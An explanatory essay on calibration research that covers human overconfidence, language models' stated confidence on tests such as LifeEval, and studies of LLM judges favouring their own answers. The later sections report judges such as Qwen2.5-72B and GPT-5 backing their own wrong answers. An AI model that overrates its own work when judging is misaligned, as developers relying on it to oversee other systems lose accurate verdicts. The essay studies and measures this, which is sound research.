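A person's impression of how they did on a test is weaker evidence about other people's scores than about their own. A bad impression can come from misjudging how the test went, from a hard test or from the person's own poor performance, and only the test's difficulty affects other people's scores.

In the example, an impression of 20 is 30 points below the prior, and the best guess is that 15 of those points are error. If tests vary as much as people do, 7.5 of the other 15 points are due to the test and 7.5 to the person. The best estimate of someone else's score is therefore 7.5 points below the prior, or 42.5. The person estimates their own score at 35, so they conclude that they did worse than others. If everyone scored 20, people would on average overestimate their own scores by 15 points and place themselves 7.5 points below the rest. On an easy test,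 an impression of 80 leads to estimates of 65 for oneself and 57.5 for others, so people conclude that they did better.

The students' estimates followed this pattern. On hard quizzes, their estimates of their own scores differed from the actual average by about 16% of the gap between that average and their original prediction. Their estimates of other people's scores differed by about 46% of the gap. The theory also explains why most people rank themselves above the median at driving, which experienced drivers find easy, but below it at juggling.

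### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) gives the example of people at the 20th percentile who place themselves at the 50th, while people at the 50th place themselves at the 60th. Kruger and Dunning attributed the effect to weak performers lacking the skills to notice their mistakes.

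Regression toward the average produces much of this pattern by itself. Suppose two people both expect to score 50 on a test, and one scores 20 and the other 80. If each gives equal weight to that expectation and to an unbiased but imprecise impression of how the test went, their estimates will average 35 and 65. The weaker one overestimates and the stronger one underestimates, although their impressions are equally accurate.

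Kruger and Dunning could still be right that weak performers have noisier impressions. If the error variance were three times as large for the person who scored 20, that person's best estimate would average 42.5. They would know less about their own performance without reasoning badly about what they knew.

In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) object that a theory about learning from a finished task cannot explain biases that exist before the task. They had 410 people solve anagrams in a double-or-quits game and found both the hard-easy and the Dunning–Kruger patterns. In their alternative theory, people who doubt a belief imagine an objection to it and treat the objection as evidence, which lowers high estimates and raises low ones. But the participants watched a one-minute demonstration before they first estimated their chances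 of success, which already gave them a noisy signal of the task's difficulty.

AI models show the Dunning–Kruger pattern too. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models with multiple-choice questions on 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated themselves, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its results. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, Michael and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was 89% confident but only 34% right, while OpenAI's o3 was 82% confident and 97% right. Regression to the mean can explain Llama's gap without bias only if the model had almost no evidence of how badly it was doing.

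### Dorst's case against calibration tests

Moore and Healy describe one way that sound reasoning can produce miscalibration. Dorst argues that miscalibration alone, whatever its cause, does not prove that anyone is irrational.

Calibration studies compare people's confidence with how often they are right, not with the confidence their evidence warrants. Dorst shows that the share of right answers is a fair substitute for warranted confidence only if two conditions hold. First, the researcher must know nothing that would justify departing from the confidence that is rational for the test-taker. Second, once that rational confidence is known, one wrong answer must not make other wrong answers more likely.

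Dorst uses an imaginary urn of 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones to show how the condition about linked mistakes can fail. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, the rational confidence in heads is 60% for every toss. But the coin will land heads either every time or never, so a rational person is certain to be miscalibrated. Mistakes on a set of geography questions can be linked in a similar way if an outdated textbook has misled the test-taker about many of them.

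The condition about the researcher's information fails when researchers sort questions into hard and easy by how many people got them right, because the test-takers did not have that information. Dorst simulated a reasoner whose confidence always equalled its true chance of being right. Its average confidence was 72.7% on simulated tests where it got 60% right, and 77% on those where it got 90% right. Even a perfect reasoner shows a hard-easy effect, because it cannot foresee the bad luck that lowers its score on some tests.

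Dorst then asked 200 Americans which of two US cities had more people, using random pairs from the 20 largest. On the questions that fewer than 75% of people got right, average confidence was 75.1% and accuracy was 45.2%. On the easier questions, confidence was 84.7% and accuracy was 92.1%. Dorst proposes comparing such results with what a rational reasoner would produce on the same test, instead of with perfect calibration.

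The best reply is that people also did poorly on that comparison. Their accuracy rose much less with their confidence than the perfect reasoner's did. Dorst got a closer match by adding random error to the reasoner's confidence, but the error needed a standard deviation of 30 percentage points on a scale of only 50% to 100%. People with errors that large are rational only on average. The simulation also rarely produced questions as hard as the real ones. Only 183 of 8 million runs had an accuracy of 51.5% or less.

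Another version, in which some people's evidence about cities was consistently misleading, fit the data well. But Dorst acknowledges that he thought of applying it only after seeing the data. If researchers can assume as much misleading evidence as they need, they can excuse almost any miscalibration. The population tests for drivers and quiz-takers avoid this problem by requiring a prior that matches the facts, though Dorst thinks we cannot assume such a prior in general.

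A more decisive test would set the difficulty in advance, make it visible to the reasoner, and compare confidence with a known probability.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues, who tested eleven AI models and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, built a test of this kind. They had already found a hard-easy effect on ordinary questions. On the LSAT puzzles, the models averaged 84% confidence and 59% accuracy. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, they averaged 82% confidence and 94% accuracy. Their confidence barely changed between the two sets, despite the large difference in accuracy. But the LSAT questions weren't labeled with how hard the models would find them.

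The new test, LifeEval, gives the model an American's sex and current age. The model guesses how old the person will be at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from US government life tables. For a guess of 78 and a margin of five years, they take each age from 73 to 83, multiply the chance of living to that age by the chance of then dying at it, and add the results.

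With the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, which they defined as one minus the chance that the best possible guess would succeed. A coefficient of 0 means overconfidence does not depend on difficulty. A coefficient of 1 means overconfidence rises by ten points when the chance of success drops by ten, which is what happens if a model's guesses are good but its confidence never changes.

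| Model | True chance of success | Stated confidence | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.168 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 |
| Average of six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.732 |

The models' guesses were about equally good, and not far below the 56.8% that perfect guesses would have achieved. The models differed mainly in how well they judged their own guesses. The reasoning models had almost the right confidence on average and adjusted it well to the difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 was about 80% confident regardless of the margin.

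### What a visible difficulty rules out

In Moore and Healy's theory, a rational person overestimates their score on a hard test because they cannot tell how hard it was. LifeEval rules out this explanation by stating the allowed margin of error in the prompt. A model told that its answer must be within one year has no reason to move its confidence toward the level that would be right for an average margin. Dorst's point about bad luck does not apply because the researchers compare confidence with a probability rather than a few outcomes.

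The prompt does not give the probability, so a model could be wrong because it doesn't know how widely ages at death vary. But that hardly justifies an answer of 34.2%. A one-year margin covers three ages, so this figure implies that, on average, more than a tenth of people die at each one. Even a rough knowledge of human lifespans shows that this is too high for anyone who is not already very old.

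The reasoning models might still have done better because they had better information, since the life tables are public and some models may have memorised them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers. Sonnet 3.7 still had a coefficient of 0.18, so general knowledge was enough for a model that used it well. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 also showed no strong evidence of having memorised the tables, but they did much worse.

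Most of the chat models' excess confidence on the narrowest margin therefore looks like an error in processing information rather than a rational response to having too little of it. The error may not be specific to how the models judge themselves, because nobody asked them to rate another forecaster's guess, and Claude Haiku 3 might have given that 80% too. The stated confidence may also not reflect a belief. Claude Haiku 3 gave only multiples of 5%, and a habit of answering "about 80%" would produce the same data.

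### Ordinary questions and newer models

Most questions are not so obviously easy or hard. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were almost as confident on hard exam questions as on easy ones. GPT-4o's confidence tracked difficulty better, but less closely than that of Moore and Healy's students. When Claude answered one question at a time, it got 90% of high-school biology questions right, with a calibration error of 2 points, and 29% of expert physics questions right, with an error of 56 points. Asking it to predict its score without answering cut the physics error to 17 points but raised the biology error to 11. Claude had become less confident overall but showed little sign of judging difficulty better. Asking for predictions this way also helped Llama 3.

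Whether it is irrational for a model to be about equally confident on hard and easy questions depends on how well it can tell them apart. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of competition maths problems by the share of other models that failed them. On harder problems, a model's answers to seven rewordings of the same question agreed less, and its solutions were longer. The correlations with difficulty were between 0.49 and 0.57, compared with about 0.25 for uncertainty over individual tokens. These patterns also held among the problems the model got right.

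A model that answers a question once has no record of how it would have answered the rewordings, but it can detect that its solution is getting long. That should lower its confidence, but only part of the way to the truth. In Moore and Healy's theory, a signal with a correlation of 0.55 with the truth justifies moving, on average, only about 30% (0.55²) of the way there from the prior. A rational model with only one such signal would therefore still show a strong hard-easy effect on ordinary maths problems. Combining several signals would reduce the effect.

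More recent tests show the same effect. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models on standard and hard tasks, and for all twelve, confidence was higher relative to accuracy on the hard tasks. Overconfidence rose from 11 to 37 points for the GPT model and from 10 to 34 for Gemini, while Claude went from 2.5 points of underconfidence to 20 points of overconfidence. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models that took a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest were barely related to how often they succeeded.

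Some newer models do much better when the difficulty is easy to recognise. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only an eyewitness could answer, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. On these, models typically stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing right among four options. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in the test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, also lowered its confidence on the unanswerable questions, but it was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. It stated a confidence either near 25% or above 80% for most of its answers.

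## Judges that favour their own answers when the right answer is known

When a model has to judge its own answer against another model's, its choices show how highly it rates its own answers, even if it never states a confidence. In early experiments of this kind, researchers could not tell whether a judge that preferred its own answers was making a mistake.

### News summaries and self-recognition

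In 2024, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* proposed that judges prefer their own work because they recognise it. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two unlabelled summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. In a separate prompt, it had to identify which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the models' preference for these summaries grew roughly in line with their ability to recognise them.

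Nobody knew which summaries were better, so a judge that recognised its own work and preferred it might have been right. The researchers acknowledged this but had some indirect evidence of bias. They measured each judge's preference as the probability it gave that its own summary was better, and for each pair of models, the two probabilities added up to more than one. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 should give its own summaries 30% on average. If it gives them 50%, at least one model is rating itself too highly.

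The sum doesn't show which model is wrong, and neither has to be wrong if they use different standards for a good summary. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

### Questions with an answer key

Chen and colleagues, who ran the maths experiment with Qwen2.5-72B, chose tasks where they could check which answers were right. Besides the 500 maths problems, they used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge and a set of Python programming tasks, which they scored by running the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o.

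Chen and colleagues then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and measured deserved and harmful self-preference separately. The deserved share is how often a judge was right when it picked its own answer. The harmful rate, which they call harmful self-preference propensity, is how often a judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong. These are percentages of different sets of cases, so both can be high at once, as they were for Qwen2.5-72B.

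| Judge | Deserved share: maths | Knowledge | Code | Illegitimate rate: maths | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 33% | 53% | 33% | 30% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 61% | 49% | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 89% | 81% | 34% | 73% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 69% | 77% | 57% | 64% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98% | 80% | 90% | 71% | 76% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 84% | 85% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

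Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for knowledge and 0.90 for code. They picked their own answers more often and were more often right to do so. However, their illegitimate rates also tended to be higher, clearly for maths and knowledge but only weakly for code. Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more confident in their answers even when those answers are wrong. They warn that such models could dismiss better answers when developers use them to oversee other AI systems.

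The trend on maths comes mostly from the Qwen models. The four Llama judges had illegitimate rates between 30% and 39%, whatever their size. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers far less often than Qwen2.5-72B did (34% against 86%), but it was less accurate overall, picking the right answer in 82% of the maths comparisons against Qwen's 92%.

Qwen's 86% is an average over seven rivals, and the figures for the individual rivals are very different:

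| Rival on maths | Qwen2.5-72B's correct verdicts | Illegitimate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96.9% | 100% |
| Phi-3.5 | 95.8% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.4% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.7% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 53% |

Against the first five rivals, Qwen backed its own answer every time that answer was the wrong one, but this happened very rarely. Only 1.2% of its verdicts against Mistral-7B were incorrect, so the 100% rate there is based on at most six of the 500 problems. Against each of these five rivals, a judge that always voted for itself without reading either answer would have been right at least as often as Qwen. Against the two strongest rivals, Qwen backed its own wrong answers only about half the time. The 86% average counts all seven rivals equally, so it mostly reflects comparisons in which Qwen was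 hardly ever wrong.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A comment on a forum post about *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* gives a reason why a judge might miss its own mistakes. To grade an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question again, and the same model will tend to give the same answer.

If so, more careful work on the second attempt should help. Chen and colleagues compared judges that replied with only a verdict, judges that first reasoned step by step, and models trained to reason at length. The long-reasoning models had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, and were built on Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. The table gives their illegitimate rates:

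| Judge and task | Verdict only | Step-by-step reasoning | Long-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, maths | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, code | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, knowledge | 76% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 34% | 21% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, code | 44% | 35% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 73% | 69% | 62% |

Long reasoning helped most with code and least with knowledge. This makes sense if the judges' main problem was that they couldn't tell which answer was right. A judge can trace through a program line by line, but reasoning won't supply a fact that the model never learned. If the judges had just been favouring themselves, it isn't obvious why the benefit would depend so much on the task.

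The last column is weaker evidence than the step-by-step column, which uses the same models as the verdict-only column. The long-reasoning versions are different models and judged their own answers, which may have contained mistakes that were easier to spot.

### A formula for measured bias

Roytburg and colleagues define a judge's bias as the difference between how often it votes for itself and how often it deserves to win:

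bias = share of votes for itself − accuracy

Accuracy here means how often the judge's own answer is the better one. The judge's votes for itself come partly from pairs where its answer is better and partly from pairs where it is worse:

share of votes for itself = accuracy × legitimate rate + (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate rate

The legitimate rate is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better. (The deserved share runs the other way: it is how often the judge's answer is better when the judge picks it.) Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives:

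bias = (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate rate − accuracy × (1 − legitimate rate)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first part unearned credit and the second part unrecognized merit. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of pairs, and the judge picks it in 90% of those pairs and in 40% of the others. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and its unrecognized merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Its bias is the difference, 0.10, which matches the gap between the 70% of pairs where it picks its own answer and the 60% where that answer is better.

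Unrecognized merit can cancel out unearned credit, so a judge that makes many mistakes in both directions can have a total bias of zero. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues focus on the illegitimate rate. But an unbiased judge can also have a high illegitimate rate, so the rate is not a good measure of bias.

### A judge with nothing to go on

Suppose a judge's answer is the right one in 70 of 100 pairs, and the judge knows this record but can't tell which pairs those are. Its best policy is to vote for itself every time, which gives 70 correct verdicts. Its illegitimate and legitimate rates are then both 100%, and its measured bias is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, even though it has made no error in reasoning.

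This judge would have to vote for its rival in 30 of the pairs to bring its measured bias to zero. It has no way to identify the right 30, so it would have to pick them at random. On average it would then be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs, so removing the measured bias would mean 12 fewer correct verdicts.

Now suppose the judge states a probability of 70% every time instead of voting. Its belief is the same as before, but its measured bias is now 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, because it can express doubt. However, its illegitimate rate is 70%, because it is just as confident in the 30 pairs where it is wrong as in the others.

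The table compares these judges with the invented model from earlier, which also gets 70% of its answers right but can recheck them. That model should be 81% sure of an answer after a clean recheck and 32% sure after a bad one. For judges that state probabilities, each of the two rates is the average probability they give their own answer.

| Judge | Illegitimate rate | Legitimate rate | Measured bias | Correct verdicts in 100 pairs |
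|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always votes for itself | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 70 |
| Votes for itself at random, 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 0 | 58 |
| Always states 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | gives no verdicts |
| Rechecks, then votes | 50% | 90% | 0.08 | 78 |
| Rechecks, then states 81% or 32% | 56% | 76% | 0 | gives no verdicts |

When a judge states probabilities, its measured bias is its average probability minus its accuracy, so checking that the bias is zero is the same as the average test for true overconfidence. A judge that said 85% every time and had an accuracy of 70% would have a bias of 0.15 and would be truly overconfident. When a judge votes instead, the measured bias also includes the effect of turning a belief into a choice.

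Statisticians know this effect from other fields. In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) studied American voter files in which a company had estimated each voter's probability of belonging to each racial group, then labelled each voter with the most likely one. In North Carolina, the labels undercounted African-American voters by 28.2%. Choosing the most likely label caused 11.9 points of this, and errors in the probabilities caused the rest. Dong and colleagues prove that choosing the most likely label can distort the totals even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Usually the largest group is overcounted, and for a judge whose own answer is right in most pairs, that group is "my answer is better".

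*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) describes how an ideal classifier chooses the likelier category more often as its evidence weakens, until it always chooses that category. The judge that always votes for itself is an example of this extreme case.

The choice of measure also affects results in real experiments. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, Chen and colleagues counted its votes and found an illegitimate rate of 86%. Roytburg and colleagues used the probability it gave to voting for itself and found 54%. Some of the difference may come from how the two teams averaged over rivals.

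The formula also gives the same result for the judge with no evidence and a judge that sees a fault in its own answer but votes for itself anyway. Both have an illegitimate rate of 100% and a measured bias of 0.3. To tell them apart, we need to know what evidence each judge had, or compare how each votes when the wrong answer is its own with how it votes when the wrong answer isn't its own.

### Why looking only at errors makes judges look biased

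The illegitimate rate leaves out every pair in which the judge was right to vote for itself, and the judge can't tell in advance which pairs those are. A judge would have a rate of zero only if it caught all its mistakes or never voted for itself. With the 70% record above, a judge that always voted for its rival would have a rate of zero but get 70 of 100 verdicts wrong.

This selection can also produce the trend that Chen and colleagues found in stronger models. Imagine four judges that are equally good at telling answers apart. Each one gets a noisy impression of which answer is better, with an AUROC of 0.82. (The impressions follow a normal distribution.) Each judge combines this impression with its own record by Bayes' rule and votes for the answer that is more likely to be right. They differ only in how often their own answer is the better one:

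| Own answer is better | Votes for itself | Illegitimate rate | Legitimate rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 17% | 63% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 26% | 74% | 74% |
| 66% | 73% | 44% | 88% | 77% |
| 90% | 98% | 85% | 99% | 91% |

None of these judges overrates itself, yet the illegitimate rate rises from 17% to 85%. A judge with a better record has more reason to trust its own answer, so it needs stronger evidence to vote against that answer. We should therefore expect the illegitimate rate to rise among stronger models even if they are no more biased than weaker ones. Chen and colleagues' practical warning still holds, because a developer who relies on a strong judge will get wrong verdicts on the problems the judge failed, whether or not it is biased.

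The same caution applies to newer models. In Pombal and colleagues' coding experiment, GPT-5 was about twenty times as likely to judge a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. But GPT-5's code failed only about 6% of the 5,685 tests. A judge that can tell the code is very good should start by giving it about a 94% chance of passing any given test, and should need strong evidence to conclude that it failed. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

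This probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5's twentyfold ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also among the four best models at the coding tasks, and it was only 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures as to pass other models'. On a benchmark of simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, Pombal and colleagues found a ratio of 1.5 for GPT-5, which chance could explain.

### Signs of a real error

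The hit-rate test avoids the selection problem because it covers all of a judge's votes for itself, and at least half of those should be right. On knowledge questions, the deserved share was below half for the two smallest judges, Llama 3.2 3B (33%) and Qwen2.5-3B (41%), and well above half for the larger ones. By this test, these two judges show the clearest signs of overrating themselves, although Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest illegitimate rate of all eleven judges on the same questions. Both seldom voted for themselves, so their figures are based on few votes.

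The results look worse for the larger judges when GPT-4o is the only rival. On knowledge questions, ten of the eleven judges were wrong more often than right when they preferred their own answer to GPT-4o's. Even Qwen2.5-72B was right only 45% of the time. But the prompt didn't identify the rival. A judge that can't tell strong rivals from weak ones will overrate its own answers against the strong ones and underrate them against the weak ones, just as people who can't tell how hard a test was will overestimate their scores on hard tests.

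Mahbub and Feng found more direct evidence that something besides a belief about the right answer affects the verdict. When they replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, the judges backed their own wrong answers less often. For four of the judges, accuracy on these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. The same changes had much less effect when a model judged two answers written by others. Since the synonyms don't change which answer is right, part of the preference must depend on wording.

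However, the change did not improve every judge. DeepSeek-V3 backed its own wrong answers less often, but it also backed its own right answers less often, so its accuracy over all comparisons dropped by 2.8 points. Judged by the illegitimate rate alone, this would have looked like an improvement.

### DeepSeek-V3's win rate

Mahbub and Feng also compared how often each model judged itself the winner with how often it really won. This comparison includes the pairs where the judge was right, so it avoids the selection problem. Five models answered 2,086 questions about long passages, each choosing an option and giving a reason. Every model then judged its own answers against the others'. Mahbub and Feng left out pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, and verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

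DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger models, ranked itself first in 73% of comparisons and won 66%. The weaker models underrated themselves because they often chose another model's reasoning even when their own answer was right.

Regression toward the average predicts the reverse. The average win rate over all the models is 50%, because each comparison has one winner and one loser, so a model that is unsure how good it is should give itself a win rate closer to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 should then give itself less than 66%, and a weak model should give itself more than its true win rate.

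Random mistakes in judging have a similar effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. If a model with these rates judged itself, it would vote for itself in 60% of comparisons when it deserved to win 50%, but only 84% when it deserved to win 90%. With fixed error rates like these, weak models overrate themselves and strong models underrate themselves.

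DeepSeek-V3 may therefore overrate itself, but the 73% is a count of votes, and forced choices push that count in the direction Mahbub and Feng observed. Among the four imaginary judges above, the one that deserves to win 66% of the time votes for itself 73% of the time, and the one that deserves to win 40% of the time votes for itself 35% of the time, although both have perfectly calibrated beliefs. The exact match with DeepSeek-V3 depends on the AUROC of 0.82, so it shows only that a rational judge could produce these figures. Leaving out verdicts that changed with the order of the answers may also have pushed the count in that direction, since those were probably the closest calls.

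### What the average test would require

Asking DeepSeek-V3 for its probability of winning each comparison would help settle the question. Those probabilities should average 66%. If they averaged 73%, DeepSeek-V3 would fail the average test, and having to choose could no longer explain the difference.

The test also applies to all five models together. Each comparison is between two models and has exactly one winner, so the stated probabilities of winning should average 50% over all comparisons and models. If the five models took part in equally many comparisons and DeepSeek-V3 won 66%, the other four won 46% on average. If DeepSeek-V3 stated 73%, the others would have to state an average of about 44% for the group to pass.

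Even if the group passed, DeepSeek-V3 could still be overrating itself, because the other models' underrating could cancel out its overrating. A group average above 50% would show that the models overrate themselves as a group, even if researchers didn't know which answers were right. The news-summary experiment used the same idea when it added up the two models' preferences for themselves.

That reasoning works only for probabilities that express beliefs. Suppose two equally good models each recheck their own answer, but not the other's, with the imperfect recheck described earlier. Each should be 64% sure of winning after a clean recheck and 17% sure after a bad one, which averages 50%. If they have to vote instead, each votes for itself whenever its recheck is clean, which happens 70% of the time. These two rates add up to 140%, although neither model overrates itself. In the news-summary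 experiment, totals above 100% are evidence of overrating only if the models' probabilities expressed their doubts rather than behaving like votes.

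## Comparing a judge's own wrong answers with another model's

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may fail to detect the error. Comparing its votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for another model's wrong answers to the same questions can help distinguish the two. If it votes for both equally often, authorship doesn't explain its votes. Roytburg and colleagues used this comparison to recheck several earlier experiments on self-preference, including Chen and colleagues' tests on maths, knowledge and code.

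### Grading as solving the question again

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge without an answer key as a solver that answers the question privately and then accepts any answer that matches its own. (This is a different team from the one that ran the Qwen experiments.) Let c be the chance that the judge solves the question correctly, and ρ the chance that it arrives at the same wrong answer as the one it is grading. It then accepts right answers with probability c and wrong ones with probability ρ, so its ability to tell them apart is:

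AUROC = ½ × (1 + c − ρ)

A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options accepts another model's wrong answer 13% of the time (ρ = 13%), which gives an AUROC of 0.73. When the wrong answer is its own, the judge is likely to make the same mistake again, so ρ is higher. If ρ reached 60%, the AUROC would be 0.5, and the judge would be no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

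Tests of the theory mostly support the link between how well a model solves questions and how well it grades answers to them. Claude Sonnet solved 27% of a set of five-option research maths questions, where guessing would get 20%. When it graded Claude Haiku's answers to such questions, its AUROC was 0.49, which is about chance. On factual questions, it solved 57% and had an AUROC of 0.74. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports that two small open-weight judges also could not tell right from wrong answers about solar-cell research without an answer key.

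The theory does not cover grading where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, for example when the units are wrong or one step of a proof fails.

### One question, several wrong answers

Roytburg and colleagues start with the questions that a judge got wrong and a rival got right. They show the judge both answers in each order and average the probability that it votes for its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer, keep the rival's answer the same, and measure the vote again. If several other models also got the question wrong, each of their answers can serve as a substitute.

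In an invented example, the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, but the judge answered B and its rival answered A. The judge gives its own answer a 70% vote when that answer comes first and 54% when it comes second, averaging 62%. Three other models also got the question wrong, and the judge gives their answers 52%, 40% and 37% against the same rival, averaging 43%. The excess for this question is 62 − 43 = 19 points.

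A paired t-test then checks whether the average excess over many questions is larger than chance would produce, by dividing the average by its standard error. If the average over 50 questions is 19 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is 30/√50 = 4.2 points and t is 4.5, which would be very unlikely without a real difference. Pairing by question matters because every judge overrates wrong answers to some questions, and a comparison across different questions would confuse the questions' difficulty with the effect of authorship.

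The swap also cancels out habits that can look like self-preference. A judge that always picks the first answer it sees gives its own answer an average vote of 50% over the two orders, and it gives the substitutes 50% too. This may have happened with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that gave its own worse answers 49.8% and the substitutes 50.0% on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

### How much self-preference remained

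Roytburg and colleagues report that, over 37,448 evaluation pairs, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds what the control predicts. The judges would have shown the other 89.6% toward a wrong answer from any author.

The paper's own descriptions of the 89.6% figure conflict. According to the abstract, the results that remain statistically significant cover 89.6% of self-preference. According to the lay summary, true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. The detailed results support neither version but fit the 10.4% figure. When the results for maths, knowledge, code, general instructions, translation, truthfulness and news summaries are weighted by the number of cases, the remaining excess is just under 10% of the original total. Almost two-thirds of those cases come from AlpacaEval, where other language models decided which answer was better, so the overall figure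 is weak evidence about questions with an answer key.

The average also hides large differences between judges and tasks:

| Task | Judge | Vote for own wrong or worse answer | Vote for substitutes | Excess (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Maths | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Knowledge | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
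| Knowledge | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Knowledge | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 | 45 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 | 56 |
| General instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 2 9B | 28.9% | 16.6% | 12.3 | 283 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

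(For Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions, the text of the paper has a drop from 49% to 3.2%, but the detailed results for individual rivals agree with the figures above.)

On maths, the average vote for a judge's own wrong answer was 39%. Averaged across the eleven judges, support for their own wrong answers exceeded support for the substitutes by only 2 points, and seven of the eleven favoured the substitutes. The average excess was 7 points on knowledge questions (from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark) and 4 points on code.

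The swap changes which judges look worst. On code, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers some of the lowest support of any judge, but it had the largest excess because it supported other models' wrong answers even less.

Much of the apparent self-preference came from Qwen2.5-72B rejecting Mistral-7B's correct answers almost regardless of what it was comparing them with. On the maths problems that Mistral solved and Qwen did not, Qwen gave its own answers a 99.6% vote and the substitutes about 95%. The gap was larger against GPT-4o, where Qwen gave its own wrong answers 41% and the substitutes about 18%. So Mistral, the rival against which Qwen looked most biased, accounts for very little of the excess, although each of these figures comes from only a few problems.

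### Uncertainty and step-by-step reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues also measured how undecided the judges were, using the entropy of each vote. If p is the probability of voting for one of the two answers, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

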